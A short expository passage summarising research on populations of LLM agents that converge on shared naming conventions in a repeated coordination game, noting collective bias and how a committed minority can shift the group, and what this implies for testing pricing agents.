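Experiments on populations of LLM agents have so far given better evidence of conventions, which agents follow because matching others benefits them. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired agents and rewarded them for choosing the same name from a list. Each agent remembered only its own recent games, yet whole populations settled on one name. A minority that always chose a different name could sometimes switch everyone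 else to it.

The populations often favoured particular names even when individual agents showed no preference before interacting. So testing one seller alone may not reveal which price a group will settle on.
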